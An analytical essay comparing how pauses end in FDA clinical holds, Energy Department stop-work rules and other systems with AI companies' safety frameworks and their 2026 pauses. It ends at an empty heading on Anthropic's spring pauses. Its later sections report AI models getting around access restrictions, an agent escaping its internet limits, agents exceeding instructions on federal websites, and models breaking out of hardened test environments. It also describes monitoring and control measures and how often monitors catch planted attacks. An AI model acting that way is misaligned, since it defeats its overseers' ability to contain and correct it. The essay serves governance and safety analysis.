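A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays a drug trial or suspends one under way. During a hold, the company running the trial can't enroll new patients, and patients already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The current regulation (eCFR, section 312.42) lists the grounds for a hold. For an early trial, they include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, a misleading brochure for investigators, and too little information to judge the risk. For a later trial, the FDA can also impose a hold if the design clearly can't answer the trial's research question.

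The FDA normally has to discuss the problem with the company before it orders a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. According to FDA guidance, these discussions resolve most potential holds. If they fail, the director of the FDA division responsible for the drug decides whether to order the hold, and cannot delegate that decision to subordinates.

The FDA can order a hold by telephone, and the division director then has up to 30 days to send a written explanation. *SOPP 8201* (2026), the internal procedure of the FDA center that regulates biological products, requires this letter to list the reasons for the hold and the steps the company should take, so the letter in effect sets the conditions for resuming.

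The company then has to respond to everything in the letter. Once it sends a complete response, the FDA has 30 calendar days to lift or keep the hold and give its reasons in writing. Even if the 30 days run out, the regulation bars the company from restarting until the FDA tells it that the hold is over.

The FDA could order holds long before it had a deadline for lifting them. When it wrote the procedure into its regulations in 1987, some commenters objected to the grounds for holds and to the procedure itself, according to the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. Congress created the 30-day duty in a 1997 law, and the FDA added it to the regulations the next year (Federal Register, 1998).

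The statute and the regulation start the 30-day review period at slightly different points. Under GovInfo's copy of the statute, the FDA must decide within 30 days of any written request to lift a hold, and the request must include enough information to support lifting it. Under the regulation, the period begins when the FDA receives a complete response, and SOPP 8201 has FDA staff decide whether a response is complete. If they find a gap, they have up to 30 days to tell the company that the review period hasn't begun.

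The FDA can also impose a partial hold, which stops one trial, or one part of a trial, and lets the rest of the program continue. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, gives the example of the drug company CytRx, whose trial went on partial hold after the death of a patient receiving the drug on compassionate grounds.

### One hold from phone call to release

Suppose a patient in a gene therapy trial develops severe liver damage, and the FDA decides that the other patients are in immediate danger. The dates below are invented, but the time limits come from the regulation and SOPP 8201.

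| Date in 2026 | What happens | Latest date allowed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The FDA phones the company and stops the trial | None |
| March 27 | The FDA sends a letter listing three problems and how to fix them | April 1 |
| May 11 | The company sends what it believes is a complete response | None |
| June 5 | The FDA replies that the answer to one problem is missing | June 10 |
| June 22 | The company sends a complete response | None |
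| July 20 | The FDA lifts the hold | July 22 |

The trial was stopped for 140 days even though the FDA met every deadline. The company spent 62 of those days preparing its responses. The FDA spent the other 78 writing its letter, finding the gap and reviewing the final response. Only the last 28 days counted toward the legal limit for a decision.

The FDA would also have met its deadline if it had written on July 20 that the new dosing plan was still too risky. The hold would have continued, and the company would have had to prepare another response. If July 22 had passed without an answer, the FDA would have broken the law, but the trial would still have been on hold.

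The rule therefore limits how long a company waits for an answer to a restart request, but it sets no deadline for reviewing the pause itself. If a company never sends a complete response, the FDA has no duty to follow up.

### How well the FDA keeps to its 30 days

In its user-fee agreement with drug companies, the FDA has promised to answer at least 90% of complete responses on time. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 shows that the agency answered 263 of 288 on time in fiscal 2024, or 91%. In fiscal 2025 it had answered 197 on time by September 30, with 25 overdue and 17 not yet due. Even if it answered all 17 on time, its rate for the year would be 89.5%, which the report rounds to 90%.

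This is a good record for difficult technical decisions, and it suggests that an expert body can work to a one-month limit. But answers that keep a hold in place count the same as answers that lift it, so the figure doesn't measure how long trials stay stopped. In 2023, members of Congress had to ask for that information about cell and gene therapies. Their letter, posted by Rep. Guthrie's office, requested the number of holds the FDA had lifted and how long it took to lift them after a company responded.

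### How often trials stop, and for how long

Most drug trials never go on hold. In fiscal 2013, the FDA's main drug center received 1,410 first-time applications to test a drug in people and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. The rate was similar for cancer drugs between 2014 and 2017, when the FDA held 75 of 956 applications, or 7.8%, according to an account of an agency analysis reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2024).

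The FDA puts newer kinds of treatment on hold more often. Outsourced Pharma (2024) reports that between 2021 and 2023 the FDA put 126 of 585 new cell and gene therapy applications (22%) on hold in their first 30 days. For biological products in general, the rate was 26% in fiscal 2021 and has fallen since. An FDA official quoted by RAPS credited the drop to early meetings with companies, new procedures and staff training.

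Total numbers are harder to compare, because different counts cover different parts of the agency. The drug center alone had 380 holds in fiscal 2022, its most in 12 years, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises*. According to Awesome Capital, The Wall Street Journal counted 747 for the whole agency in 2022, using records it obtained from the FDA.

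Of the 125 drugs that went on hold in fiscal 2013, 64 came off hold within a year, after a median of 111 days and a range of 32 to 341. That median leaves out the other 61 drugs. The median for all 125 is the time taken by the 63rd drug to come off hold, which was the second-slowest of the 64. It was therefore between 111 and 341 days, and probably much closer to 341.

Of the 25 drugs for rare diseases on hold, 19 were released within the year, compared with 45 of the other 100. Holds on cell and gene therapies also tended to last for months. Companies announced 33 of them between 2020 and 2022. When researchers counted, the FDA had lifted about 80% of these, after an average of 6.2 months. That average again leaves out the holds that hadn't ended, and companies may not announce minor ones.

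The causes help explain why so many holds end. Of the 125 holds in fiscal 2013, 60 involved the quality of the product, and in 22 of those the company had not supplied a proper certificate of analysis for the drug or its ingredients. The plan for treating patients was a problem in 67 holds, sometimes along with other problems. In 62 of those, the plan lacked a safeguard or had a similar gap, and no one had seen the drug harm people. A company can fix such a problem once it has the FDA's letter. An AI company whose model has deceived its testers may not know what would count as a fix, so a 30-day limit on answering restart requests might do little to shorten its pause.

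### When the default is to start

The FDA uses the opposite default for a trial that hasn't begun. The company may start the trial 30 days after submitting its application unless the FDA has ordered a hold. A reviewer who needs more time has to act before then, whereas a reviewer can prolong an existing hold by not responding.

Reviewers can get more time by ordering a hold. Outsourced Pharma reports that members of Congress urged the FDA's biologics center not to use holds this way, though nobody seems to have measured how often it did. The complaint complicates the evidence from drug approvals, where hurried reviewers seemed to lean toward approval. When silence counts as approval and a refusal can be reversed later, a hurried reviewer may well prefer to refuse.

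SOPP 8201 contains some steps to prevent this. When resources allow, staff try to send their questions to the company by day 21 so that it can reply in time. The review team gives the division director its recommendation at least two business days before the deadline. These steps leave time to settle small problems without a hold and make it less likely that the director first sees the case on the afternoon of the deadline.

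### When a hold goes on for years

If every trial of a drug has been on hold for a year or more, the FDA may move the application to inactive status. It first notifies the company, which has 30 days to argue against the change. Once the application is inactive, investigators must return or dispose of the drug. To resume trials, the company must submit a new plan and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can order another hold.

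The FDA may propose to terminate the application after five years of inactive status. The company then has 30 days to respond, and if it doesn't, the regulation requires termination. The whole process takes at least six years, although the FDA can terminate much sooner if a trial is dangerous.

These steps give an abandoned trial a formal end, which a paused AI project may never get. They are also slow and mostly optional, because under the regulation the FDA "may" act after one year and after five. A long hold does not always mean the drug has failed. Lovo-cel, bluebird bio's treatment for sickle cell disease, had a year-long hold, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. The FDA later approved it.

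### Stop-work authority at Department of Energy sites

The US Department of Energy owns the nation's nuclear weapons laboratories and many other hazardous sites, and contractors run most of them. Its 2006 worker safety rule, part 851 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows workers who discover an imminent danger or another serious hazard to stop the work if they act responsibly and follow the contractor's approved procedures. Workers may also refuse a task if they reasonably believe that it could kill or seriously injure them and that there isn't time to go through the usual channels.

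The rule requires contractors to respond promptly to reports of hazards, but it doesn't define "promptly" in hours or days. This hardly matters for a loose guardrail, because the supervisor is nearby and the crew wants to get on with the job. The lack of a deadline matters more when managers stop work across a whole building and the repair involves several departments.

Restarting a nuclear facility can require a much longer procedure. Order 425.1D, which the department issued in 2010, required a readiness review before a facility that officials had shut for safety reasons could restart. The contractor first checked that its equipment, staff and procedures were ready, and a team from the department then made its own check. Reviewers sorted their findings into those the contractor had to fix before the restart and those that could wait. A designated official decided whether to authorize the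 restart.

This procedure is thorough about the evidence, and separating urgent repairs from the rest keeps small faults from delaying a restart. But the facility stays shut until the contractor meets a sequence of conditions, and the review has no deadline, so there is no on-time rate to compare with the FDA's 91%. Some halts at Los Alamos National Laboratory lasted months or years.

### Four defaults compared

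| System | Who may stop work | Who must respond, and by when | If no one acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon cord | Any worker on the line, by calling for help | The team leader, before the work cycle ends | The line stops |
| Restraining order | A judge, at one party's request | The judge, within 14 days, or 28 with an extension | The order lapses |
| Clinical hold | An FDA division director | The FDA, within 30 days of a complete response | The trial stays stopped |
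| Energy Department stop-work | Any worker who finds a serious hazard | The contractor's managers, "promptly" | A facility that needs a readiness review stays shut |

Who has to hurry depends on whether the pause ends or continues if no one makes a decision. When a restraining order is about to lapse, the party who wanted the stop has to get a decision from the judge. A clinical hold stays in place until the FDA lifts it, so the company that wants to restart has to satisfy the agency. In both systems, someone other than the judge or the FDA has the most to lose from delay, and the deadline exists partly to protect that party.

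The FDA's rule is the clearest example of a duty to decide that doesn't include a duty to restart. Its weakness is that the agency faces little consequence for being late in any single case. The 90% target helps because it gives Congress a yearly figure for late answers.

None of the four systems has every time limit that an AI pause could need. The andon has a very short limit on the first look and none on the restart. The courts limit the length of the whole emergency stop, but the judge has no good option when the facts take longer than that to establish. The FDA limits how long a restart request can wait, but a trial can stay on hold indefinitely if the company never submits a complete request.

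### What depends on an outside authority

Toyota runs the andon without outside help, and pays for both the team leaders' spare time and the line stoppages. An AI company could similarly keep someone on call who can judge an alarm and whose other work can wait.

The restraining order depends on a judge who works for neither side and can punish anyone who disobeys. It also depends on each side having its own lawyer and a reason to press its case. Inside an AI company, the team whose training run was paused will press for a hearing, but the engineer who raised the alarm may have nobody to argue for keeping the run stopped, and may report to a manager who wants it restarted.

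A clinical hold depends even more on outside authority, because the company needs the FDA's permission to resume, even if it stopped the trial itself. SOPP 8201 allows the FDA to impose a hold after a company reports its own safety stop, without first trying to resolve the problem. A company that disagrees can ask the agency to reconsider. Major disputes go through a separate process with a 30-day target, which the FDA met in 15 of 16 responses in fiscal 2024, counting disputes of all kinds.

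To restart work at one of the Energy Department's nuclear sites, the contractor has to convince an official of the department, which owns the facility. An AI company usually owns its models and runs its own tests, so the same executives can judge the evidence and decide whether to restart, unless the company has given that power to someone else.

An AI company can copy much of the FDA's procedure without an outside authority. It can name one decision-maker, send the team a dated list of problems, answer a restart request within 30 days and count its late answers. But its executives could extend the limit to 60 days on day 29, which the FDA can't do because Congress put the 30-day limit in a statute.

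## What do AI companies' safety rules say about how a pause ends?

OpenAI's published rules require staff to halt work on the most dangerous models until the safeguards are good enough. The rules give the chief executive the final decision but set no date for it. Anthropic used to promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, but since February 2026 its commitment to the strictest safety standards has depended on what its competitors do. The law adds little, because lawmakers have written more about how to stop an AI system than about when it may start again.

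### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three AI abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They are biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, meaning speeding up AI research.

Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, it might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards for such a model during development too, even if it doesn't plan to release it.

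In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, but deals mainly with models that OpenAI has already deployed.

| Part of the rule | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
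|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a Critical threshold | The remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| What stops | Further development | Deployment |
| Who reviews | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders | The same group, with outside experts "as available and appropriate" |
| By when | No time limit | No time limit |
| Resumption conditions | OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards, and they sufficiently minimize the risk | Extra measures sufficiently minimize the risk |
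| Who decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive names; the board of directors may reverse the decision | Refers to the Preparedness Framework |

Neither framework has an explicit rule for what happens if nobody acts, but the wording implies one. If OpenAI must halt development "until" it meets a condition, development stays halted by default.

The Preparedness Framework also has no provision for partial resumption. It requires OpenAI to halt "further development," with no exception for smaller experiments or safety research. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, a rule that does not appear in the framework but may have been better than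 the written one.

### A standard that OpenAI had yet to write

Read literally, the Critical halt ends when OpenAI has "specified" the right safeguards, which it could do just by writing them down. A separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so the company also has to put them in place.

The framework's appendix gives possible examples of such safeguards for models at the High level, such as training a model to misbehave and checking that the monitoring system catches it at a high rate. It has no comparable examples for the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, noted that the responses to Critical thresholds were still unspecified. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

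*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, calls this exit condition "completely circular." This slightly overstates the problem, because writing a standard is a definite step, and in August OpenAI did describe stricter requirements for isolating and monitoring its models. But under this rule the company writes the test after the pause has begun, when it knows how the paused model performs and how much the delay is costing.

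The post's other complaint, that OpenAI has never published the standard its reviewers apply, is harder to answer. Even if the company followed its process perfectly, outsiders could not check whether a restart was justified. A board member would have the same problem unless management supplied the standard privately.

OpenAI is not the only company with this gap. The post describes a literature review of developers' frameworks and several outside proposals, done with help from Anthropic's Claude. The review found numerical thresholds for how capable a model must be before a company has to act, but none for how good the safeguards must be before work resumes. An AI-assisted search could have missed something. The main exception it found was a five-level scale from the research institute RAND for how well a company protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from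 theft. A company can test whether its security reaches a given level, but strong security against theft doesn't show that the model itself is safe.

According to the post, the closest existing proposal is from Alaga and Schuett, who set a higher bar for resuming work than for stopping it. Suppose a company stops training when its monitor catches fewer than 95 of 100 planted attacks. A monitor that really catches 95% of attacks would pass a repeat of that test about 62% of the time, so the company could resume training without having fixed anything. If ending the pause required catching at least 98, the same monitor would pass only about 12% of the time. The difficulty is choosing the numbers, and according to the post, the proposal doesn't define what counts as adequate for each dangerous ability.

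### Reviewers who cannot block a restart

The Safety Advisory Group can recommend going ahead, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. OpenAI wrote these options for deployment decisions, but a request to restart development would raise the same questions. The framework doesn't limit how many times the group can ask for more evaluation or how long each round may take.

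However, the framework states that the group has no ability to "filibuster," or keep a project stopped by delaying. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and may make decisions without its participation. This prevents an overcautious reviewer from stalling a project by never deciding, but it also means that the chief executive can restart the work before the reviewers have finished. A review deadline would be less drastic, since the chief executive could demand an answer by a certain date without bypassing the reviewers.

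The board of directors is the main check on this power. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. But the framework doesn't require the committee to review every restart, and it doesn't set a waiting period between the chief executive's decision and the restart, so the board might reverse a decision after the run has already been going for several days.

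OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent dangers. Staff can ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate an immediate reaction with the leadership. The framework has no similar procedure for a pause that has gone on too long. Employees can also report possible violations of the framework, but a five-month pause would not be one, because the framework doesn't limit how long a pause can last.

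A competitor's behavior can also change the resumption conditions. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguard requirements. It must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Paused work could become eligible to restart because of a rival's release, even though nobody had made the work safer. It is easy to have stronger protections than a careless rival, so the effectiveness of these conditions depends mostly on how honestly OpenAI judges the overall risk.

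### Pauses that begin with an incident

The Preparedness Framework requires a halt based on what a model can do, so it doesn't cover every reason for a pause. Suppose a model below the Critical level switches off the program that logs its actions. The framework lists attempts to undermine safeguards as a research category and suggests making the safeguards robust to the behavior. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it is to check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. Neither passage requires anyone to stop the model.

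OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework outlines the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Response teams establish the cause, scope and impact of an incident and contain it if necessary. After the investigation, the company works on longer-term fixes and holds a retrospective "if needed." The outline does not specify whether contained work can restart after the investigation, after the fixes, or only after the retrospective, and these could be months apart.

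The Frontier Governance Framework contains one practice that would help if OpenAI extended it to pauses. When the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold, so someone can later check whether those conditions have occurred. If OpenAI refused to restart a project, a similar record would list what would have to change before the company reconsidered. The paused team would then know what to work toward, and the next reviewer would have a reason to reopen the case.

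### The promised rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite, already in progress, of a document that mostly dates from 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the old text no longer fit the systems OpenAI was building.

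OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite. It declared Astra a Critical model under the old text on September 1. Four weeks later, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn this and related practices into rules.

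Such a requirement would put the burden of proof on the team, whether or not its run had been paused. OpenAI hopes the documents will eventually become full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star." Until then, reviewers will need a way to tell when an incomplete argument is good enough. Without one, this condition could keep a project paused as long as the condition it replaces.

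### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with a set of required protections. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI.

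PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording of the promise, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures can't keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under this promise, a pause would last until the protections caught up, and nobody could say in advance how long that would take.

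Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July 8, 2026 version sets out both in a table. One row covers AI systems that could do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

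At that point, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, test its models' behavior systematically, and publish reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding. They call for a developer to make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that neither hostile states nor its own employees could use them to cause one. Anthropic writes in its policy that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It has instead made commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting the same standard.

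Anthropic has also changed how it describes the decision to go ahead. Under the 2025 policy, the decision depended on whether the risk was below an acceptable level. The new policy requires Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks of training or deploying them. A very useful model could meet this standard with a level of risk that would have stopped it under the old policy. Weighing benefits against risks also gives a reviewer a reason to consider what would be lost by delay, which an absolute limit on risk leaves out.

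### The argument over the change

Anthropic's reason is that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to build safeguards while others pressed on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes this situation had "not yet arisen," but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

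In a headline, PC Gamer accuses Anthropic of ditching a defining promise because rivals were "blazing ahead." Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum post, dispute whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause alone. One quotes an earlier essay on such commitments, according to which developers would delay their work "if needed" to get safeguards in place. The commenter acknowledges that the essay didn't explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but thinks it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for when competitors carry on. The essay also includes a warning that responsible developers might keep such commitments while others ignored them.

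According to Anthropic's new policy, the company had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. This account mostly settles what the old policy required, and Anthropic has now given up that commitment.

Whether that was a mistake depends on how much one company can accomplish by pausing alone. Anthropic is probably right that a company that paused alone for a long time would lose influence and do little to slow the others. This argument is weaker against short pauses, which weaken a company's position less and can prevent accidents that only it could cause. A developer whose own model might break out of a test has a good reason to stop that test even if every rival continues.

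A commitment that depends on competitors also does little to start a pause. Suppose three companies each promise to hold back if they are confident the other two are doing so. If all three are already holding back, each has a reason to continue. If none of them is, the promises require nothing, even if all three would prefer a joint pause. One company has to go first, or all three have to agree on a starting date. The pause is also fragile once it begins, because if one company restarts, the other two are free to follow whether or not they have fixed their own problems.

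The reviewer's job also gets harder, because Anthropic's staff may now have to know what is happening inside rival companies, which usually keep it secret. Under the old promise, they could in principle decide whether a pause should end by examining only their own models and safeguards. Anthropic would prefer that third parties, probably under national regulation, judge whether each developer's safety argument is adequate. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this by agreement in the meantime.

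Anthropic's April freeze on RL environments came weeks after version 3.0, which suggests the company is still willing to pause its own work without the promise. But a company that pauses by choice has made no public commitment about what must be true before it restarts.

Anthropic also revised the policy four times between February 24 and July 8, an average of once every 34 days, so a two-month pause could easily begin under one version and end under another. Frequent revision lets Anthropic correct mistakes, but a company could also rewrite an inconvenient condition while the work it applied to was still paused. It could guard against this by judging each pause under the text in force when the pause began, unless the board approved a change.

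### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar. South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. A California bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Perez argues that lawmakers have treated stopping as an engineering problem when it is also a question of who has the authority to act and on what evidence. None of the forty laws, standards and policies in Perez's survey fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when to resume. In the United States, Congress has not created a system for halting AI, and state laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure.

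Lawmakers may have focused on how a stop begins because stops are rare. Perez had two language models from different companies classify some 1,400 reports of harm involving AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. For AI agents, the missing element was mostly the technical means to stop them, while for economic and informational harms it was mostly legal or institutional. People probably intervene more often than these figures suggest, because a system stopped before it causes harm is unlikely to appear in a collection of harmful incidents.

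California's law and the EU code matter more for the companies' own projects. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives an indirect view of what they require, because OpenAI wrote it to satisfy both. It contains several time limits:

- OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models.
- It assesses the framework itself at least every 12 months.
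- It publishes material changes to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.
- It reports serious incidents to the authorities by the legal deadlines.

None of these is a review deadline for a pause. If either law required one, OpenAI would have had good reason to include it here, so its absence suggests that neither does. The six-month check is the closest, but it is for confirming that a report is still accurate, not for deciding whether paused work should restart. A training run that stops before its model is deployed might never come up in that check.

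This gap in the laws may come from the companies' own safety frameworks. GovAI notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If the early frameworks explained when to stop much better than when to resume, laws modeled on them would tend to do the same.

The US government can also stop an AI system without a law written for the purpose. On June 12, 2026, it used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew both from everyone because it couldn't sort users by nationality. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but argued for a clear and fair process set by statute. Access returned in stages after the company trained a new filter against the weakness that had prompted the order. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping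 AI barely address this kind of staged reopening, so Anthropic and the government had to work out the conditions for restoring access while the models were offline.

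## How were the 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed and ended?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their most advanced work several times in 2026, and most of these pauses lasted between two and six weeks. The companies reviewed the work themselves and usually restarted it piece by piece, under tighter security and monitoring. They often published what had to change before a restart, but rarely a date for the decision. The clearest exception is a training run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 and may postpone again.

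### An early pause inside OpenAI

Before the larger halts of the summer, OpenAI stopped internal use of a model that had been getting around its restrictions. The company used these failures to build new tests and safeguards, tested the changes and then restored limited access, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Several weeks later, it reported no further serious breaches. It had deliberately made the first controls strict, and later adjusted them to interrupt legitimate work less often.

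Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI for pausing and for describing the pause in detail, but objected that controls around a model don't change the model, which may still break rules whenever that helps it finish a task. If so, a company can meet every monitoring and containment condition for resuming without fixing the original fault. The same objection applies to most of the year's later restarts.

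### OpenAI's July halt and two weeks without RL

OpenAI's emergency halt after the Hugging Face hack in July covered only research runs with code execution or internet tools. OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way to execute code "fairly quickly," then examined each training run, test or other computing job to decide whether it could safely restart. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes first.

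Reviewing jobs one at a time makes sense because the danger depends on what each job lets the model access. A job that only involves writing code in a sealed environment can restart long before one that needs the internet. But a pause that ends this way has no single end date. OpenAI's August account gives no deadline for the last job and doesn't identify who approved each restart.

OpenAI also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Staff used the time to harden the research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend monitoring to more of the work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also shifting resources toward safety.

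OpenAI revealed the two-week pause on August 18, after it had ended, so there was no announced length to compare with the actual one. The new monitoring continued to use computing power after the restart. OpenAI estimates that it needs about 20% as much as the model activity it monitors.

### Astra and the largest training run

On August 7, OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. Other Astra work continued, with monitoring wherever the model acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would be slower until the right safeguards were in place, so the pause had a condition for ending but no end date. OpenAI also promised that government agencies and selected safety organizations would test Astra's abilities, but it did not state a role for them in the decision to restart.

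Eleven days later, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment research first, so those researchers were among the first to regain access to the model.

Twenty-five days after announcing the restrictions, on September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. These findings are compatible because the restart depended on the quality of the safeguards, regardless of how dangerous the model was.

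The published evidence included two comparisons of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test based on the July incident and ran it without the models' usual safeguards. Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of the trials, and Astra never did.

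Astra clearly did better than Sol, but whether it did well enough is harder to judge, because OpenAI's August announcements had set no pass mark. Even if 91.5% was enough, outsiders can't tell whether 85% would have been.

OpenAI's largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold for more than two weeks. On August 18, the company still wanted more evidence from smaller runs and gave no restart date. It restarted the run ten days later, on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. If the hold began with the July halt, it lasted between five and six weeks.

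OpenAI still had some smaller experimental runs on hold on September 1. Two weeks earlier, small runs had been going ahead while the largest one waited. OpenAI didn't explain the change, and the two sets of small runs may not be the same. The largest run probably had the most people pushing for a restart, while an experiment can wait for months without anyone outside its team noticing. OpenAI called the remaining hold temporary but gave no date or condition for ending it.

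When OpenAI first announced the Astra restrictions, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that they would last under commercial pressure and noted the lack of a referee. Much of the work did restart within weeks. OpenAI may have finished an urgent repair quickly, or it may have settled for less than it first intended, and only someone who had seen both the test results and the standard could tell which.

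### OpenAI's September halt

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access. Five days later, OpenAI announced a broader pause than the one in July. It covered training, testing and tool use by its newest models, according to 吴's report for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026). ChatGPT and OpenAI's public service for software developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

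News reports differ on what led to this halt. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, points to another disclosure, made a few hours earlier, that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The Chinese reports instead connect the halt to the breach of September 20.

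The cause of the pause determines what a reviewer should check. OpenAI had already blocked the network weakness in two separate places when it announced the halt, but that repair would not be enough if the worry was that agents keep exceeding their instructions. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, a condition vague enough to cover both problems, and it gave no date.

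OpenAI reported the restart on October 23, four weeks after announcing the halt. Work may have resumed some days before that report, so the pause may have been slightly shorter. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments and an exercise in which its strongest models attacked the barriers around them. The models found ways out of hardened systems and new routes to the internet. The exercise was a more demanding check than reading a safety plan, although OpenAI ran it on its own systems.

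OpenAI decided not to restart the training run behind the September 20 breach and to begin a new one with more alignment training, according to 北京商报, even though the old run already penalized this kind of escape. It made that decision within five days of the breach, but the public did not know when to expect a decision on the rest of the work.

The same breach tested OpenAI's 30-minute limit on unresolved security alarms. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff began reviewing it three minutes later. But they ended the run only after two and a half hours, as 吴 reported. They may have paused the agent well before then, or the alarm may have had a lower priority than the rule covers. If neither is true, staff missed the limit less than five weeks after OpenAI published it.

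The breach also came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest RL run, which raises the question of whether the August restarts came too early. OpenAI considered the breach less serious than its previous incidents, and its monitoring caught it quickly, which is roughly what the new safeguards were for. But the safeguards didn't prevent the escape, and OpenAI still judged the problem serious enough to stop again. None of the reports connects the breach to the largest run, so it is weak evidence about that particular restart, though stronger evidence that the August safeguards as a whole were incomplete. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

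### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The model had been due out in October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

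OpenAI has little commercial reason to go back to GPT-6.1 now that a newer model is available, so it may never have to decide whether to release the older one. But it still has to know whether the newer model has the same fault, and reviewing GPT-6.1 is one way to find out.

### Anthropic's spring pauses

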